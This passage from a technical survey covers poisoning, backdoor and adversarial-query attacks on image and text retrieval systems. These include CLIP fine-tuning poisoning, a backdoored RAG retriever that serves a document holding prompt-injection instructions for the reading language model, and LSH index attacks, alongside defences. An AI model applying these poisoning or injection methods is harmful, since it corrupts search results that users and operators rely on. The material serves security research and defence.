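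Yang and colleagues measured the 20.0% baseline with random captions from the test set instead of the sheep captions, and some of those random captions really are about aeroplanes. With the sheep captions, CLIP put an aeroplane in the top ten only 3.2% of the time before any fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned after a filter had removed suspicious pairs did so 1.6% of the time. The rise from 20.0% to 93.6% therefore understates the poisoning's effect.

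The same problem affects the weakest result, Attack II on COCO. After the attack, a dog photograph ranked first for just 1.2% of boat captions, slightly less often than in the baseline. But about one random caption in 78 describes a dog, and a dog photograph is the right answer for that caption. Before fine-tuning, CLIP ranked a dog photograph first for 0.4% of the boat captions. By either comparison, the attack almost never put a dog photograph first on COCO.

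COCO was also a harder test because its search collection had 3,900 images, compared with 500 for Flickr-PASCAL. On average, about 15 images ranked ahead of the best-placed dog in COCO and about two ahead of the best-placed aeroplane in Flickr-PASCAL, or 0.4% of the collection in both cases. It is unknown whether an unwanted image would still reach the first page in a collection of millions.

One aeroplane among ten results counts as a success here, a much easier test than PADHASH's 13 of 40.

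As with PADHASH, the poisoning rate also understates the size of the attack. The 125 mismatched pairs are 0.08% of the training set, but the half of PASCAL used for training has only 125 captions labelled as sheep. Flickr adds some unlabelled sheep captions. Among the labelled captions, the model was therefore trained on about as many sheep captions paired with aeroplane images as with sheep images. In the two-image example above, equal numbers of right and wrong pairs would make the two scores equal. That fits the finding that an aeroplane nearly always reached the top ten but came first only 28% of the time.

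Yang and colleagues also tried every combination of PASCAL's 20 categories. Most worked, but it was hard to make other captions return pictures of people. Many photographs in the other categories also contain people, so the training set held far more correct examples than the labels indicated, and the poison was smaller in proportion to them.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's usual data either. In another test, the poisoned training set was Visual Genome, a separate collection of captioned images. It has no category labels, so the researchers found suitable pairs by searching the captions for words such as "lamb" and "jet". When they then searched the PASCAL test images using sheep captions, 96.0% of the captions returned an aeroplane in the top ten.

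### Either encoder can carry the attack

Training can bring the embeddings of a sheep caption and an aeroplane image closer together by moving either one or both. To see which mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated Attack II with one or both encoders frozen, so that training could not change them. The results are averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL.

| Encoders that training could change | Aeroplane first | Aeroplane in top ten | Images ahead of the first aeroplane |
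|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.8% | 95.8% | 2.4 |
| Image only | 13.0% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| Text only | 25.1% | 88.3% | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 1.9% | 83.6 |

Poisoning either the text encoder or the image encoder alone is enough for the attack to work. Poisoning only the text encoder put an aeroplane first more often, while poisoning only the image encoder more reliably got one into the top ten. In the single COCO run, poisoning only the text encoder did better on both measures, though poisoning only the image encoder gave a better average rank.

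The text-only result matters for operators who leave the image encoder unchanged to avoid re-encoding a large collection. Their search results would still change, even though every stored embedding would stay the same.

It is less clear which encoder the poisoning disturbs more. In the main comparison, the image embeddings moved further from those of a clean model than the text embeddings did. But when the researchers repeated the measurement five times on Flickr-PASCAL, the text embeddings moved further (an average cosine distance of 0.103, against 0.094 for images). The differences are small, and the frozen-encoder results are a better guide to what an attacker can do.

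### How few pairs are enough?

A year earlier, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, had used far fewer pairs to attack models trained from scratch. They paired one target photograph with several captions describing an unrelated category, such as basketball, and added these pairs to the training set. Three pairs among 3 million made the model choose that category, out of 1,000, for the photograph 40% of the time. Fifteen pairs among 15 million worked 20% of the time.

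The attacker has to pair the photograph with many different captions about basketball. If the attacker repeated a single caption, the model could reduce its loss by moving only that caption's embedding towards the photograph's. With many captions, moving the photograph's embedding is easier than moving all the captions' embeddings.

Unlike PADHASH, this attack needs a copy of the target photograph in the training set. It was tested on image classification rather than search with text queries. The model compared each photograph with descriptions of the 1,000 categories, which amounts to a small search where the photograph is the query and only the first result counts. A photograph that has moved close to "basketball" should also rank higher in a text search for "basketball", as in Attack I, but it would have to compete with real pictures of basketball. Carlini and Terzis write that they confirmed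 the text encoder can be attacked too, but they concentrated on images.

Their experiments also bear on a question that PADHASH left open, whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training set. In a backdoor test, 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, the attack stayed effective until the training set reached a million pairs and then weakened. This suggests that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned pairs, and that this minimum rises slowly, if at all, over a wide range of training-set sizes. Yang and colleagues kept the share fixed at 0.24% and cut COCO to a half and a quarter of its size. The attack's success showed no relation to size, even though the number of poisoned pairs fell to about 355. This would be expected if 355 pairs were already more than enough.

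*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improved the captions. Web captions describe a background as well as an object, and the background may fit another category better than the chosen one. The method removes a few words at a time from each caption to isolate the background, then ranks captions by how well that background fits the chosen category. Many categories have too few good captions, so a language generator then writes additional ones similar to the best.

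For the triggerless attack, they gave each of 24 photographs 35 such captions and trained CLIP models from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. On data from Conceptual Captions, the dataset behind Carlini and Terzis's 40% result, the attack succeeded for 23 of the 24 photographs (95.8%), compared with 15 (62.5%) for ordinary captions chosen by Yang and colleagues' method. On data from YFCC, another web collection, the success rates were 91.7% and 66.7%. The models were weak. Even without poisoning, the YFCC model classified only 11% of ordinary test images correctly.

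These success rates again measure misclassified photographs. Yao and colleagues tested search with text queries only for their two backdoors. One trigger was the meaningless word "zx", and the other was a polite sentence asking for high-quality results. When the word was added to a caption about something else, the top result was a boat 92.7% of the time on Conceptual Captions and 70.6% on YFCC. With the sentence, the figures were 98.7% and 79.1%. Without an attack, the top result was a boat 0.4% of the time.

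The near-perfect search results in *ToxicTextCLIP* are therefore evidence about backdoors. Yang and colleagues' older, lower figures are still the most direct evidence about unmodified text queries that return images.

### Changing what a word means

Poisoning of text search began with attacks on the embeddings of single words. Before models such as BERT, many language systems used GloVe or word2vec, which give each word one fixed embedding based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) showed in *Humpty Dumpty* that an attacker who adds to this text can choose which words get similar embeddings.

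The difficulty is to predict how added text will move an embedding without retraining for every attempt. They found a simple estimate of how strongly two words u and v attract each other:

M(u, v) = max(log C(u, v) − B(u) − B(v), 0)

C(u, v) counts how often the words appear near each other, giving closer appearances more weight, and B(u) and B(v) correct for how common each word is. Two words can also be close because they appear near the same other words, as "terrible" and "horrible" do, even if they rarely appear together. The estimate of this second kind of closeness compares the two words' full lists of M values. The attacker works out the smallest change to the counts that would bring the words close together, then writes short word sequences that produce it.

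Because of the logarithm, going from one shared appearance to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. A made-up word is especially easy to move because the attacker writes every context it appears in.

Schuster and colleagues used this to attack a search engine for résumés. The engine matched keywords, but it also expanded each query with the nearest neighbours of its words, so that a search for one term would find close synonyms. The attacker put an invented word in a résumé, where it could pass for a Twitter handle, and added text to a copy of Wikipedia so that the word became a neighbour of "iOS" or "devops". In GloVe, an average of 661 added sequences made the invented word the nearest neighbour for 17 of 18 target words. Word2vec was harder to attack, and about 215 sequences worked for seven of the 18.

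The experiment used about 2,000 résumés. When the engine added one neighbour per query word, the attacker's résumé rose from a median rank of 88 to 1 for single-word queries and from 103 to 6 for whole job titles. With five neighbours per word, it rose only from 107 to 10 for single words and from 111 to 14 for job titles, probably because the other neighbours brought in competing résumés.

The recruiters' queries are ordinary, so this is triggerless poisoning of text search. The attacker also needs an item in the collection, their own résumé. But Schuster and colleagues attacked a list of fixed word embeddings attached to a keyword engine. They did not attack the embeddings of a modern retriever, which encodes a whole question at once, so the same word can affect the result differently in different sentences.

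### Has anyone done this to a modern text retriever?

Text retrievers like the one by Karpukhin and colleagues learn from pairs of questions and passages with the same kind of loss as CLIP, so adding mismatched pairs to their training data should poison them too. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) came closest to showing this.

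Their attacker gives the victim a collection containing one malicious document, along with a dataset for fine-tuning the retriever. The dataset includes poisoned pairs that match questions about a chosen topic with the malicious document. That document contains instructions for the language model that will read it, such as recommending a link. Fine-tuning changes only the query encoder, so the embeddings of the stored documents stay the same, as in Yang and colleagues' text-only test.

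After fine-tuning, the poisoned retriever ranked the malicious document first for all questions about Alzheimer's disease when searching 3,633 medical documents, and for 99% when searching more than 5 million general ones. For nutrition, a broader topic with no single keyword, the rates were 97% and 98%. The high rates were clearly due to the training. When Clop and Teglia planted documents written to match the topic without changing the retriever, one came first between 6% and 63% of the time. On other queries, the poisoned retriever's precision was within a percentage point of that of a retriever fine-tuned on clean data.

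Clop and Teglia call this a backdoor and the topic its trigger. In practice it behaves like triggerless poisoning of a whole subject, because people ask about Alzheimer's disease anyway and nobody alters their questions. One could still defend the term, since a topic is a kind of pattern in the input. The attack differs from the image attacks in how much the attacker controls. Their attacker supplies the whole fine-tuning dataset and the collection, whereas someone who publishes poisoned pairs online and hopes that others collect them controls a few examples in a dataset of unknown contents.

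Two other attacks on text retrievers are less relevant here because they rely on a trigger in the query. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) keeps every training pair correct and uses grammatical errors as the trigger. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained retrievers to fail on questions containing a trigger such as the word "author", and ordinary questions that happened to contain that word also failed. Their attacker trains the retriever and supplies the finished model, so the attack doesn't require poisoning the victim's data.

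Two more attacks do work on chosen, unmodified queries, but they change the model directly. *DisarmRAG* (2025) has "poisoning" in its subtitle, but it edits the retriever's parameters. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) does the same to two recent retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3. Both attacks are model poisoning in NIST's terms.

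Xu, Hua and Xiao argue that attacks should be distinguished by what activates them, regardless of whether the retriever was poisoned, fine-tuned or edited. That is reasonable for predicting which users will see bad results, but operators also need to know how the attacker compromised the retriever. Cleaning its own training data doesn't protect a company that downloads a finished retriever. A company that trains on pairs collected from the web is exposed even if every model file it downloads is genuine.

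Nobody appears to have published the full triggerless attack on a modern text retriever. In this attack, the attacker adds a few pairs to training data they don't otherwise control, so that a chosen question returns a chosen passage. A clean-label version, in which every pair is correct, also seems to be unpublished. It may be harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, although *Winter Soldier* applied gradient matching to text.

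Poisoning with mismatched pairs will probably work here too, given Clop and Teglia's results and the shared training method. The number of pairs needed is unknown, but an experiment to find it need not be large, since text retrievers can learn from small training sets.

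## How do adversarial queries differ, and how are they defended against?

In an adversarial query attack, the attacker alters only the query image and does not tamper with the retrieval model, so searches with the original image still return the right results.

In the eight-bit example, the attacker can put the unwanted image first by flipping bits 1, 4 and 5 of the dog photograph's code. The network outputs a number for each bit, such as 0.2 for bit 1 and 0.9 for bit 2, and the sign function turns these numbers into bits. Changing the pixels shifts the numbers, and a bit flips when its number crosses zero, so bit 1 is easier to flip than bit 2. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and changes too small to see can add up to a large shift if they all move a number in the same direction.

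The attacker uses a gradient to choose how to change the query. This gradient measures how each pixel affects the query's code, whereas the gradient in PADHASH was taken with respect to the model's parameters.

### Away from the original, or towards a target

*HAG*, the first attack of this kind on deep hashing, comes from *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (2020). It is untargeted. If x is the original query, x′ the altered one, h the model's code and d the Hamming distance, the attacker solves

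maximise d(h(x′), h(x)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The best possible outcome for the attacker is the opposite code, with all K bits flipped. A stored image that was m bits from the original code is K − m bits from the opposite one, so the ranking reverses. In the example, each dog goes from one bit away to seven, and the unwanted image goes from six to two. The unwanted image now ranks first only because it used to rank last, so the attacker can't choose which images replace the dogs.

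In *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the HAG attack on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with several labels each. With 64-bit codes, HAG lowered mean average precision from 77.8% to 14.1%. Their own attack also uses the codes of other images, moving the query away from those that share its labels and towards those that don't. It lowered mean average precision to 11.7%.

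Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, let the attacker choose the results. The attacker takes n images x₁, …, xₙ from the unwanted category and solves

minimise (1/n) Σ d(h(x′), h(xᵢ)), with the same limit on pixel changes

Hamming distance counts the bit positions where two codes differ, so the attacker can find the code with the smallest average distance to the target images by choosing each bit separately. If six of nine target images have + in some position and three have −, choosing + leaves three disagreements and choosing − leaves six. The best code therefore takes the majority value at every position. Bai and colleagues call this the anchor code, and the attacker steers the query towards it. An attacker who aimed at one randomly chosen target image might pick an unusual one, whose neighbours belong to other categories.

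### Getting past the sign function

A slight change to a pixel usually leaves an image's binary code unchanged. The sign function that produces the code is flat everywhere except at zero, so an attacker can't use its gradient to decide how to change the image.

Bai and colleagues replaced it with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. They also replaced the Hamming distance with the dot product, since the two are equivalent for binary codes. With a as the anchor code and f(x′) as the network's outputs, the attacker solves

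minimise −(1/K) a · tanh(α f(x′)), with the same limit on pixel changes

The factor α is needed because tanh also flattens when an output is large. For an output of 3, the slope is about 0.01 with α = 1 and 0.09 with α = 0.1. Bai and colleagues kept α at 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps, then raised it in stages to 1 over the next 1,000 to bring the smooth curve closer to the sign function.

Flat regions also hinder attacks outside hashing. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) covers models that identify where a photograph was taken by matching it to stored ones. Its attack avoids a common type of loss that is flat when the model is confidently right, because that loss would leave those queries unattacked.

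### Results with full access to the model

Bai and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet queries against a VGG-11 hashing model that the attacker could read completely. They measured success by targeted mean average precision (t-MAP), which treats the attacker's target category as the correct answer. These are the results for 48-bit codes.

| Query | t-MAP |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1.6% |
| Photograph with random noise of the same size | 1.9% |
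| Altered towards one target image | 62.5% |
| Altered towards the anchor code of nine target images | 82.3% |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the direction of the changes matters far more than their size. Ordinary queries scored 67.8% at finding their own category, and the altered queries scored higher at finding the unwanted one. This is probably because the codes of ordinary photographs are scattered around the center of their category, while the attack moves the query's code toward that center.

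Later attacks needed much less computation. In *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an untargeted attack on NUS-WIDE with 64-bit codes. Precision fell from 78.1% to 63.8% after one step, 13.4% after ten and 11.9% after 100. Searching directly with the code the attack pushed queries toward gave 11.8%, so more steps could hardly have lowered precision further.

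### Results without access

An attacker who cannot read the victim's model can prepare the query on another model and hope that it also works on the victim's. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *You See What I Want You to See*, tested this with six networks trained on 100 ImageNet categories, preparing queries on each one and trying them on the other five. They counted an attack as successful if the query returned at least ten images from the target category with codes within five bits of the query's code. Standard methods worked nearly every time on the model used to prepare the query, but in a preliminary test less than 1% of attacks worked on a different one. The query's code has to be within a few bits of the target images' codes, and two separately trained models can give the same category quite different codes.

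Xiao and Wang improved transfer by looking for alterations that still work after random noise is added. Such a query should sit well inside the region that fools the attacker's model, which makes it more likely to fool the model under attack too. Success averaged 1.8% for typical query-target pairs, compared with 0.5% for a standard method. For pairs whose codes were already fairly close (6 to 18 bits apart on the attacker's model), it averaged 16.9%, compared with 11.1%. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32, four times the limit in most hashing studies.

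Bai and colleagues' attack transfers especially badly between models. In *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021), queries their attack prepared on an AlexNet model raised t-MAP on a VGG-11 model by only 0.5 points. The paper's own method, which trains a network to generate the alterations, raised it by 8.8 points.

The strongest recent attacks on hashing use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *HUANG*, Huang and Shen (2025) attacked three hashing methods in what they describe as a black-box setting. Against the hashing method DPSH with 32-bit codes on NUS-WIDE, their attack reached a t-MAP of 63.5%, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier attack. Unaltered queries scored 46.4%, because photographs with several labels often share one with the target by chance, so the attack added about 17 points.

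*DiffHash* reports a larger effect. It uses a text description of the target to guide changes to the compressed version of the image that a diffusion model works on. Queries prepared on a ResNet-50 scored between 61% and 67% on five other networks, where unaltered queries scored 7% to 9% and Bai and colleagues' attack 11% to 12%. These queries transferred much better than any from 2021, but the lead over older attacks is uncertain. With full access to the model, *DiffHash* reports a t-MAP of 36.1% for Bai and colleagues' attack on NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes, while Bai and colleagues measured 85.7% and Yuan and colleagues 70.9%. The hashing models differed, but a gap this large suggests that the older attack performed well below its best in the *DiffHash* comparison. That comparison also limits each pixel change to 8, but the published *DiffHash* algorithm has no step that enforces the limit.

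Attackers can instead send trial queries to the victim's system and adjust the image based on the results. Xiao and Wang note that this typically takes several thousand queries, which a service could notice or charge for. In *Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) attacked hashing models that use text to search for images and images to search for text. Their attack performed as well as earlier ones with fewer interactions.

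*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts from a blank canvas and changes random pixels, keeping the changes that raise the similarity score to a chosen target. The attack needs only the scores, not the model's parameters, and it changed less than 1% of the colour values on average. The intended target came first 94.1% of the time for CLIP on ImageNet and 85.8% for DINOv3, a recent image model trained without captions. These models use ordinary embeddings, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with the sign function. The task is also easier because the image doesn't have to keep looking like a dog. A person would see at once that the image is odd, but an automated system might not.

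### Training on altered queries

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered images by including them in its training. At each step of Yuan and colleagues' version, the defender alters the training images to move their codes as far as possible from the correct ones, then updates the model to give the altered images the correct codes. An extra term in the loss also trains the model on the unaltered images.

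The table gives mean average precision for 64-bit codes, before and after this training.

| Dataset | Ordinary queries | Queries altered by HAG |
|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 81.9% → 70.1% | 22.6% → 60.9% |
| NUS-WIDE | 78.1% → 60.6% | 13.6% → 52.9% |
| MS-COCO | 56.6% → 52.0% | 13.9% → 36.7% |

Precision on ordinary queries falls by 17.5 points on NUS-WIDE, although Yuan and colleagues describe the defense's effect on these queries as slight. Precision on altered queries rises by 39.4 points there, so average precision across all searches would improve only if more than about three in ten queries were altered. An operator might still accept the loss if a single successful attack could do serious harm, as in face recognition. An earlier method in the same comparison lowered ordinary precision less on NUS-WIDE, to 67.9%, but it also protected less, with precision of 42.3% under HAG.

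*Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) reports much worse results on CIFAR-10 with a general-purpose form of adversarial training that needs less computation. In the most robust version, precision without an attack fell from 85.4% to 76.9%, and precision under a 100-step attack rose only from 3.3% to 13.0%. The same model scored 32.8% against an eight-step attack, so testing with a weak attack can make a defence look more than twice as good.

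### Detecting altered queries

These results led Xiao, Wang and Gao to leave the model alone and reject suspicious queries instead. Their detector makes three checks.

- *Distance to the results.* HAG pushes a query towards the opposite code. In the eight-bit example that code happened to be near the unwanted image, but 64-bit codes leave much more empty space. With ideal codes and many categories, the opposite code is about 32 bits from a typical category, and almost always between 20 and 44. The detector therefore rejects a query whose nearest results are unusually far away.
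- *Outputs that are too clean.* An ordinary photograph might produce outputs such as 0.8 or −0.7 before the sign function. A targeted attack keeps pushing them towards exactly +1 or −1, so the detector rejects queries whose outputs are suspiciously close to those values.
- *Sensitivity to blurring.* Blurring removes some of the fine alterations but barely affects what an ordinary photograph shows. The detector rejects a query if its outputs change too much when the image is blurred.

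With thresholds that rejected 5% of ordinary queries, the detector missed at most 1.3% of targeted attacks on any of four datasets. It missed 7.5% of HAG's queries on CIFAR-10 and under 0.5% on the other three datasets. Ranking quality did not suffer for the queries that passed, and a search still took less than 50 milliseconds on average.

A false alarm rate of 5% is high for a public search engine, though. If 100 of a million daily queries were altered, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also reject about 50,000 unaltered ones, so only about one rejection in 500 would be correct. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

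An attacker who knows about the checks can also design queries to pass them. Xiao and colleagues tested this with pixel changes of up to 32 and allowed 10% false alarms. The detector caught 95.6% of these queries on CIFAR-10 and 88.2% on ImageNet, but only 62.0% on NUS-WIDE and 46.5% on MS-COCO. Blurring alone caught less than 4% on every dataset. Evading all three checks makes the attack harder. At the setting that best avoided detection, the detector caught about 40% of queries, but the attacker produced a working query only about 45% of the time.

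Other researchers have changed the search method. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) mentions RetrievalGuard, an image search method that returns the single nearest neighbour and stays accurate when an attacker perturbs the image.

Neither adversarial training nor query detection is designed for a poisoned model that receives an unmodified query. PADHASH's dog photograph contains no added noise for blurring to remove, and it was not altered to push the model's outputs towards +1 and −1. Its code is close to those of the unwanted images, so the results are not unusually far from the query. The poisoned model might still respond unusually to a blurred copy, but Xiao and colleagues tested only altered queries on clean models.

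Adversarial training makes a model treat a slightly altered photograph like the original. If poisoning has already given the original the wrong code, the training extends that code to the altered copies. Adversarial training might also disrupt poisoning as a side effect, because it changes the gradients that the attacker tried to match, but Yuan and colleagues measured a different effect.

### Queries that defeat the index

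Attacks can also make retrieval fail when no trained model is involved. Comparing a query with every stored code is slow for very large collections, so some systems use *locality-sensitive hashing* (LSH), which checks only a few likely candidates. Each hash function reads a few randomly chosen bit positions and groups stored codes that agree there. For example, a function that reads bits 2, 6 and 7 puts the dog photograph and both stored dogs in one group and the unwanted image in another. The system uses many hash functions and compares the query only with codes that share at least one group with it.

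Two similar codes occasionally share no group, so the search misses a near neighbour. The designer can make this failure probability, δ, as small as needed by adding functions. But the guarantee assumes that nobody chooses queries based on earlier answers.

*On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) shows how to make a locality-sensitive hashing index fail. The index should find any stored code that differs from the query in at most r bits. The attacker doesn't know which bits the hash functions read, but can learn about them by searching.

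1. The attacker picks a stored code z that has no others nearby and queries a code q slightly less than r bits away from it.
2. Starting from q, the attacker flips more bits, one at a time, moving away from z until the search stops returning it. Every function that still grouped the query with z must read the last bit flipped.
3. The attacker goes back to q and flips only that bit. This moves q one bit further from z but breaks at least one of the remaining matches.
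4. The attacker repeats this until no function groups q with z. The code q is still within r bits of z, but the search returns nothing.

The number of queries grows with log(cr) × log(1/δ), where cr is the largest distance at which the index may return a result. Random queries would take about 1/δ attempts. If δ is one in a million and cr is 100 bits, then before constant factors the attack takes roughly 130 queries, compared with a million random ones. The proof requires an isolated stored code. Random data usually contains one, but real collections may not.

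*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, January 2026) presents four constructions for indexes that withstand an even stronger attacker, who chooses the whole collection and has unlimited computing power.

The simplest construction returns a random choice from all the valid neighbours, so its answers reveal almost nothing about the hidden hash functions. It becomes slow if many stored codes lie just outside the required distance. A second construction divides the collection into buckets and keeps many copies of the index for each. It combines the copies' yes-or-no answers using differential privacy, which adds noise to hide what any one copy contributed, then searches a promising bucket in full. A third splits the space around the query into rings and searches one that is not too crowded, which helps when the index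 is allowed to return fairly distant neighbours. The last uses enough hash functions that, with 99% probability, the index answers every possible query correctly.

Robustness requires extra time or storage. The table applies their formulas to a million stored codes and a million queries, for an index that may return neighbours up to twice the required distance. The last row assumes 64-bit codes. All figures are relative to ordinary LSH and ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

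| Construction | Time per query | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid neighbour | 1×, or more in crowded regions | 1× |
| Private answers from buckets | 40× | 160× |
| Rings around the query | 19× | 19,000× |
| Correct for every query | 1× | 64× |

For short binary codes, the last construction looks the most practical of those with a guaranteed speed. Its storage grows with code length, so it would suit long embeddings less well. These are mathematical results, and they leave out constants that could matter a lot in a working system.

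### Who would send an altered query?

Li and colleagues argue that attacks on the query are "not a practical concern", because someone has to search with the altered image. Bai and colleagues imagine a child who searches with a cartoon picture that an attacker has altered and gets violent images back, but the attacker would first have to get that picture to the child. This is a real obstacle, but PADHASH also depends on people searching with one particular photograph. An attacker who can spread that photograph could spread an altered copy instead, without poisoning anything or waiting for the owner to retrain. PADHASH's advantage is that it can also affect searches with a photograph that people already have.

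The objection mostly does not apply when the searcher is the attacker. Yuan and colleagues describe an intruder who presents an altered face image to a recognition system so that it retrieves somebody else. A person could also use Kapralov and colleagues' method to get a near-copy of a banned image past a filter that looks for close matches.

A searcher may also try to extract items from the collection. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes an attack on systems that retrieve private images and use them to generate new ones. The attacker sends an image with a faint written instruction telling the generator to reproduce the retrieved images. The attacker then uses each reproduced image to build the next query, which reaches another part of the collection.

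Some searchers alter queries to protect themselves. Xiao and Wang cite earlier work on images that hide what a person is looking for but still retrieve it. Someone inspecting such a query would see a flower, while the search engine would look for a tower, as the searcher intends.

Xiao and Wang's attacker can put an altered image in the collection and wait for ordinary users to find it, instead of sending a query. This works because Hamming distance is the same in both directions, so if an altered image retrieves a target photograph, a search with the target photograph can also retrieve the altered image. Checking incoming queries would not stop this, because the users' photographs are unaltered.

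## How does a backdoor differ from poisoning that needs no trigger?

"Backdoor" describes what sets off an attack, a trigger in the query, while "training-data poisoning" describes how the attacker changed the model, so an attack can be both. *BadHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and CIBA, from *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021), plant backdoors in image search by poisoning the training images. PADHASH also poisons training images but has no trigger. DarkHash is a backdoor without training-data poisoning, because the attacker alters the finished model and never touches the victim's training set. DisarmRAG, which edits a finished retriever to change the results for chosen questions, is neither a backdoor in this sense nor training-data poisoning.

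| | Attacker changes the training data | Attacker changes the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Query must contain a trigger | BadHash, CIBA | DarkHash |
| Works on chosen, unmodified queries | PADHASH | DisarmRAG |

In NIST's broader sense of "poisoning", all four cells of the table qualify.

### The same recipe with and without a trigger

Carlini and Terzis's triggerless attack paired one photograph with many captions about basketball. To turn it into a backdoor, they paired many different photographs with such captions and put the same small checkerboard patch on each photograph. The patch is the only thing these photographs have in common, so the model connects it with basketball in any photograph that carries it.

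The 16-by-16-pixel patch covered about 0.5% of the image. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, the model put patched photographs in the attacker's category about half the time. The backdoor required about a hundred times as many poisoned pairs as the triggerless attack, but it worked on photographs the attacker had never seen.

### Why correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant

In Carlini and Terzis's attack, the captions were wrong, so the patch was the only thing in the image that could explain them. CIBA, by contrast, is a clean-label attack. If the attacker wants queries with the trigger to return pictures of yurts, the poisoned images must be real pictures of yurts, so the model can learn the right code for them from the shape of the tent and ignore the patch.

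Gao and colleagues showed how large this problem is by testing BadNets, a 2017 attack that pastes a patch onto images. They measured success by t-MAP, as Bai and colleagues did for adversarial queries. When they patched 5% of the training images and changed the labels of those images to "yurt", t-MAP was 99.8%. When they patched 0.6% of the training images, all of which really showed yurts, t-MAP was 1.3%. Part of the gap must come from the smaller number of patched images, but CIBA reached 66.8% with the same 0.6%.

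CIBA solves this by making the yurts harder to recognise before adding the trigger. An attacker could do this with HAG, the adversarial attack that pushes an image's code as far as possible from the original, but HAG shifts the codes of all the images in a category in the same way. In the eight-bit example, the codes of stored dog images A and B differ in two bits. If HAG flips all eight bits of both codes, they still differ in two bits, so the model can still learn one compact code for the whole group without using the trigger.

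Gao and colleagues therefore also push the images away from one another. If hᵢ is the code of image i on a clean model and hᵢ′ its code after the changes, the attacker solves

maximise λ · (average distance between hᵢ′ and hⱼ′ over all pairs) + (1 − λ) · (average distance between hᵢ′ and hᵢ)

with no pixel value changing by more than about 8 out of 255. They call these changes "confusing perturbations" and set λ to 0.8 in the main experiments. In a separate test with one target category per dataset, λ = 1 worked best on two of the three datasets. In those cases, spreading the images apart was enough, and pushing them away from their original codes added nothing.

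There is a limit to how far the codes can spread. At each bit position, the most pairs disagree when half the codes have + and half have −, so the average distance can't be much more than half the code length. (Gao and colleagues' theorem gives a limit half as large, because their proof counts each pair once where the formula counts it twice. The attack doesn't depend on it.)

Training still has to bring these images' codes together because they share a label, and the trigger is now the easiest feature for the model to use. To check that the model was using it, Gao and colleagues compared the code of a triggered photograph with that of a black image containing only the trigger. The two codes became more similar during training, and ended up closer with CIBA than with HAG's perturbations.

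### A trigger that already half works

In CIBA, the attacker also designs the trigger, a square patch 24 pixels wide in the bottom right corner of the image. The attacker pastes the patch on many training images and adjusts its pixels to move the images' codes towards the anchor code of the target category. This anchor code is the majority-vote code that Bai and colleagues introduced for adversarial queries. The attacker then uses the same patch in the poisoned images and, later, in the queries.

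The table gives t-MAP for 48-bit codes, averaged over five target categories. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs. In each attack, Gao and colleagues poisoned 60 of about 10,000 training images.

| What the attacker adds to the training images | ImageNet | Places365 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 19.2% | 22.3% | 25.5% |
| Trigger only | 54.8% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Trigger and random noise | 48.9% | 42.0% | 27.2% |
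| Trigger and HAG's perturbations | 68.8% | 82.7% | 58.3% |
| Trigger and confusing perturbations (CIBA) | 74.7% | 90.9% | 63.5% |

Precision on ordinary queries changed by at most 0.2 points. Much of the attack's success comes from the designed trigger, and the confusing perturbations raise success five to eight points above what HAG's perturbations achieve.

The clean model's 19.2% on ImageNet is surprisingly high, since ordinary queries scored only 1.6% in Bai and colleagues' tests on a similar model. This is probably because the designed patch works as a weak adversarial attack even without poisoning. On MS-COCO, chance matches matter more. The clean model scored 77% when the target was people with skis, because so many photographs contain people, but only 3% when it was giraffes. CIBA raised these scores to 91% and 47%.

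The poisoning rate of 0.6% understates how much of the target category the attacker needs to alter. Gao and colleagues' ImageNet training set had 100 images per category, so an attacker targeting yurts altered 60 of the 100 yurt images. On Places365, the attacker altered 60 of the 250 images in the target category. Their attacker modifies images already in the training set, so these figures don't directly describe an attacker who can only upload new ones.

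The attacker in the main experiments also knows the network's architecture. Gao and colleagues tested an attack prepared entirely on a VGG-11 model against other architectures, using a larger trigger and 90 poisoned images. The t-MAP was 36% on VGG-13, 62% on ResNet-34 and 49% on ResNet-50, compared with 2% to 13% for clean models.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

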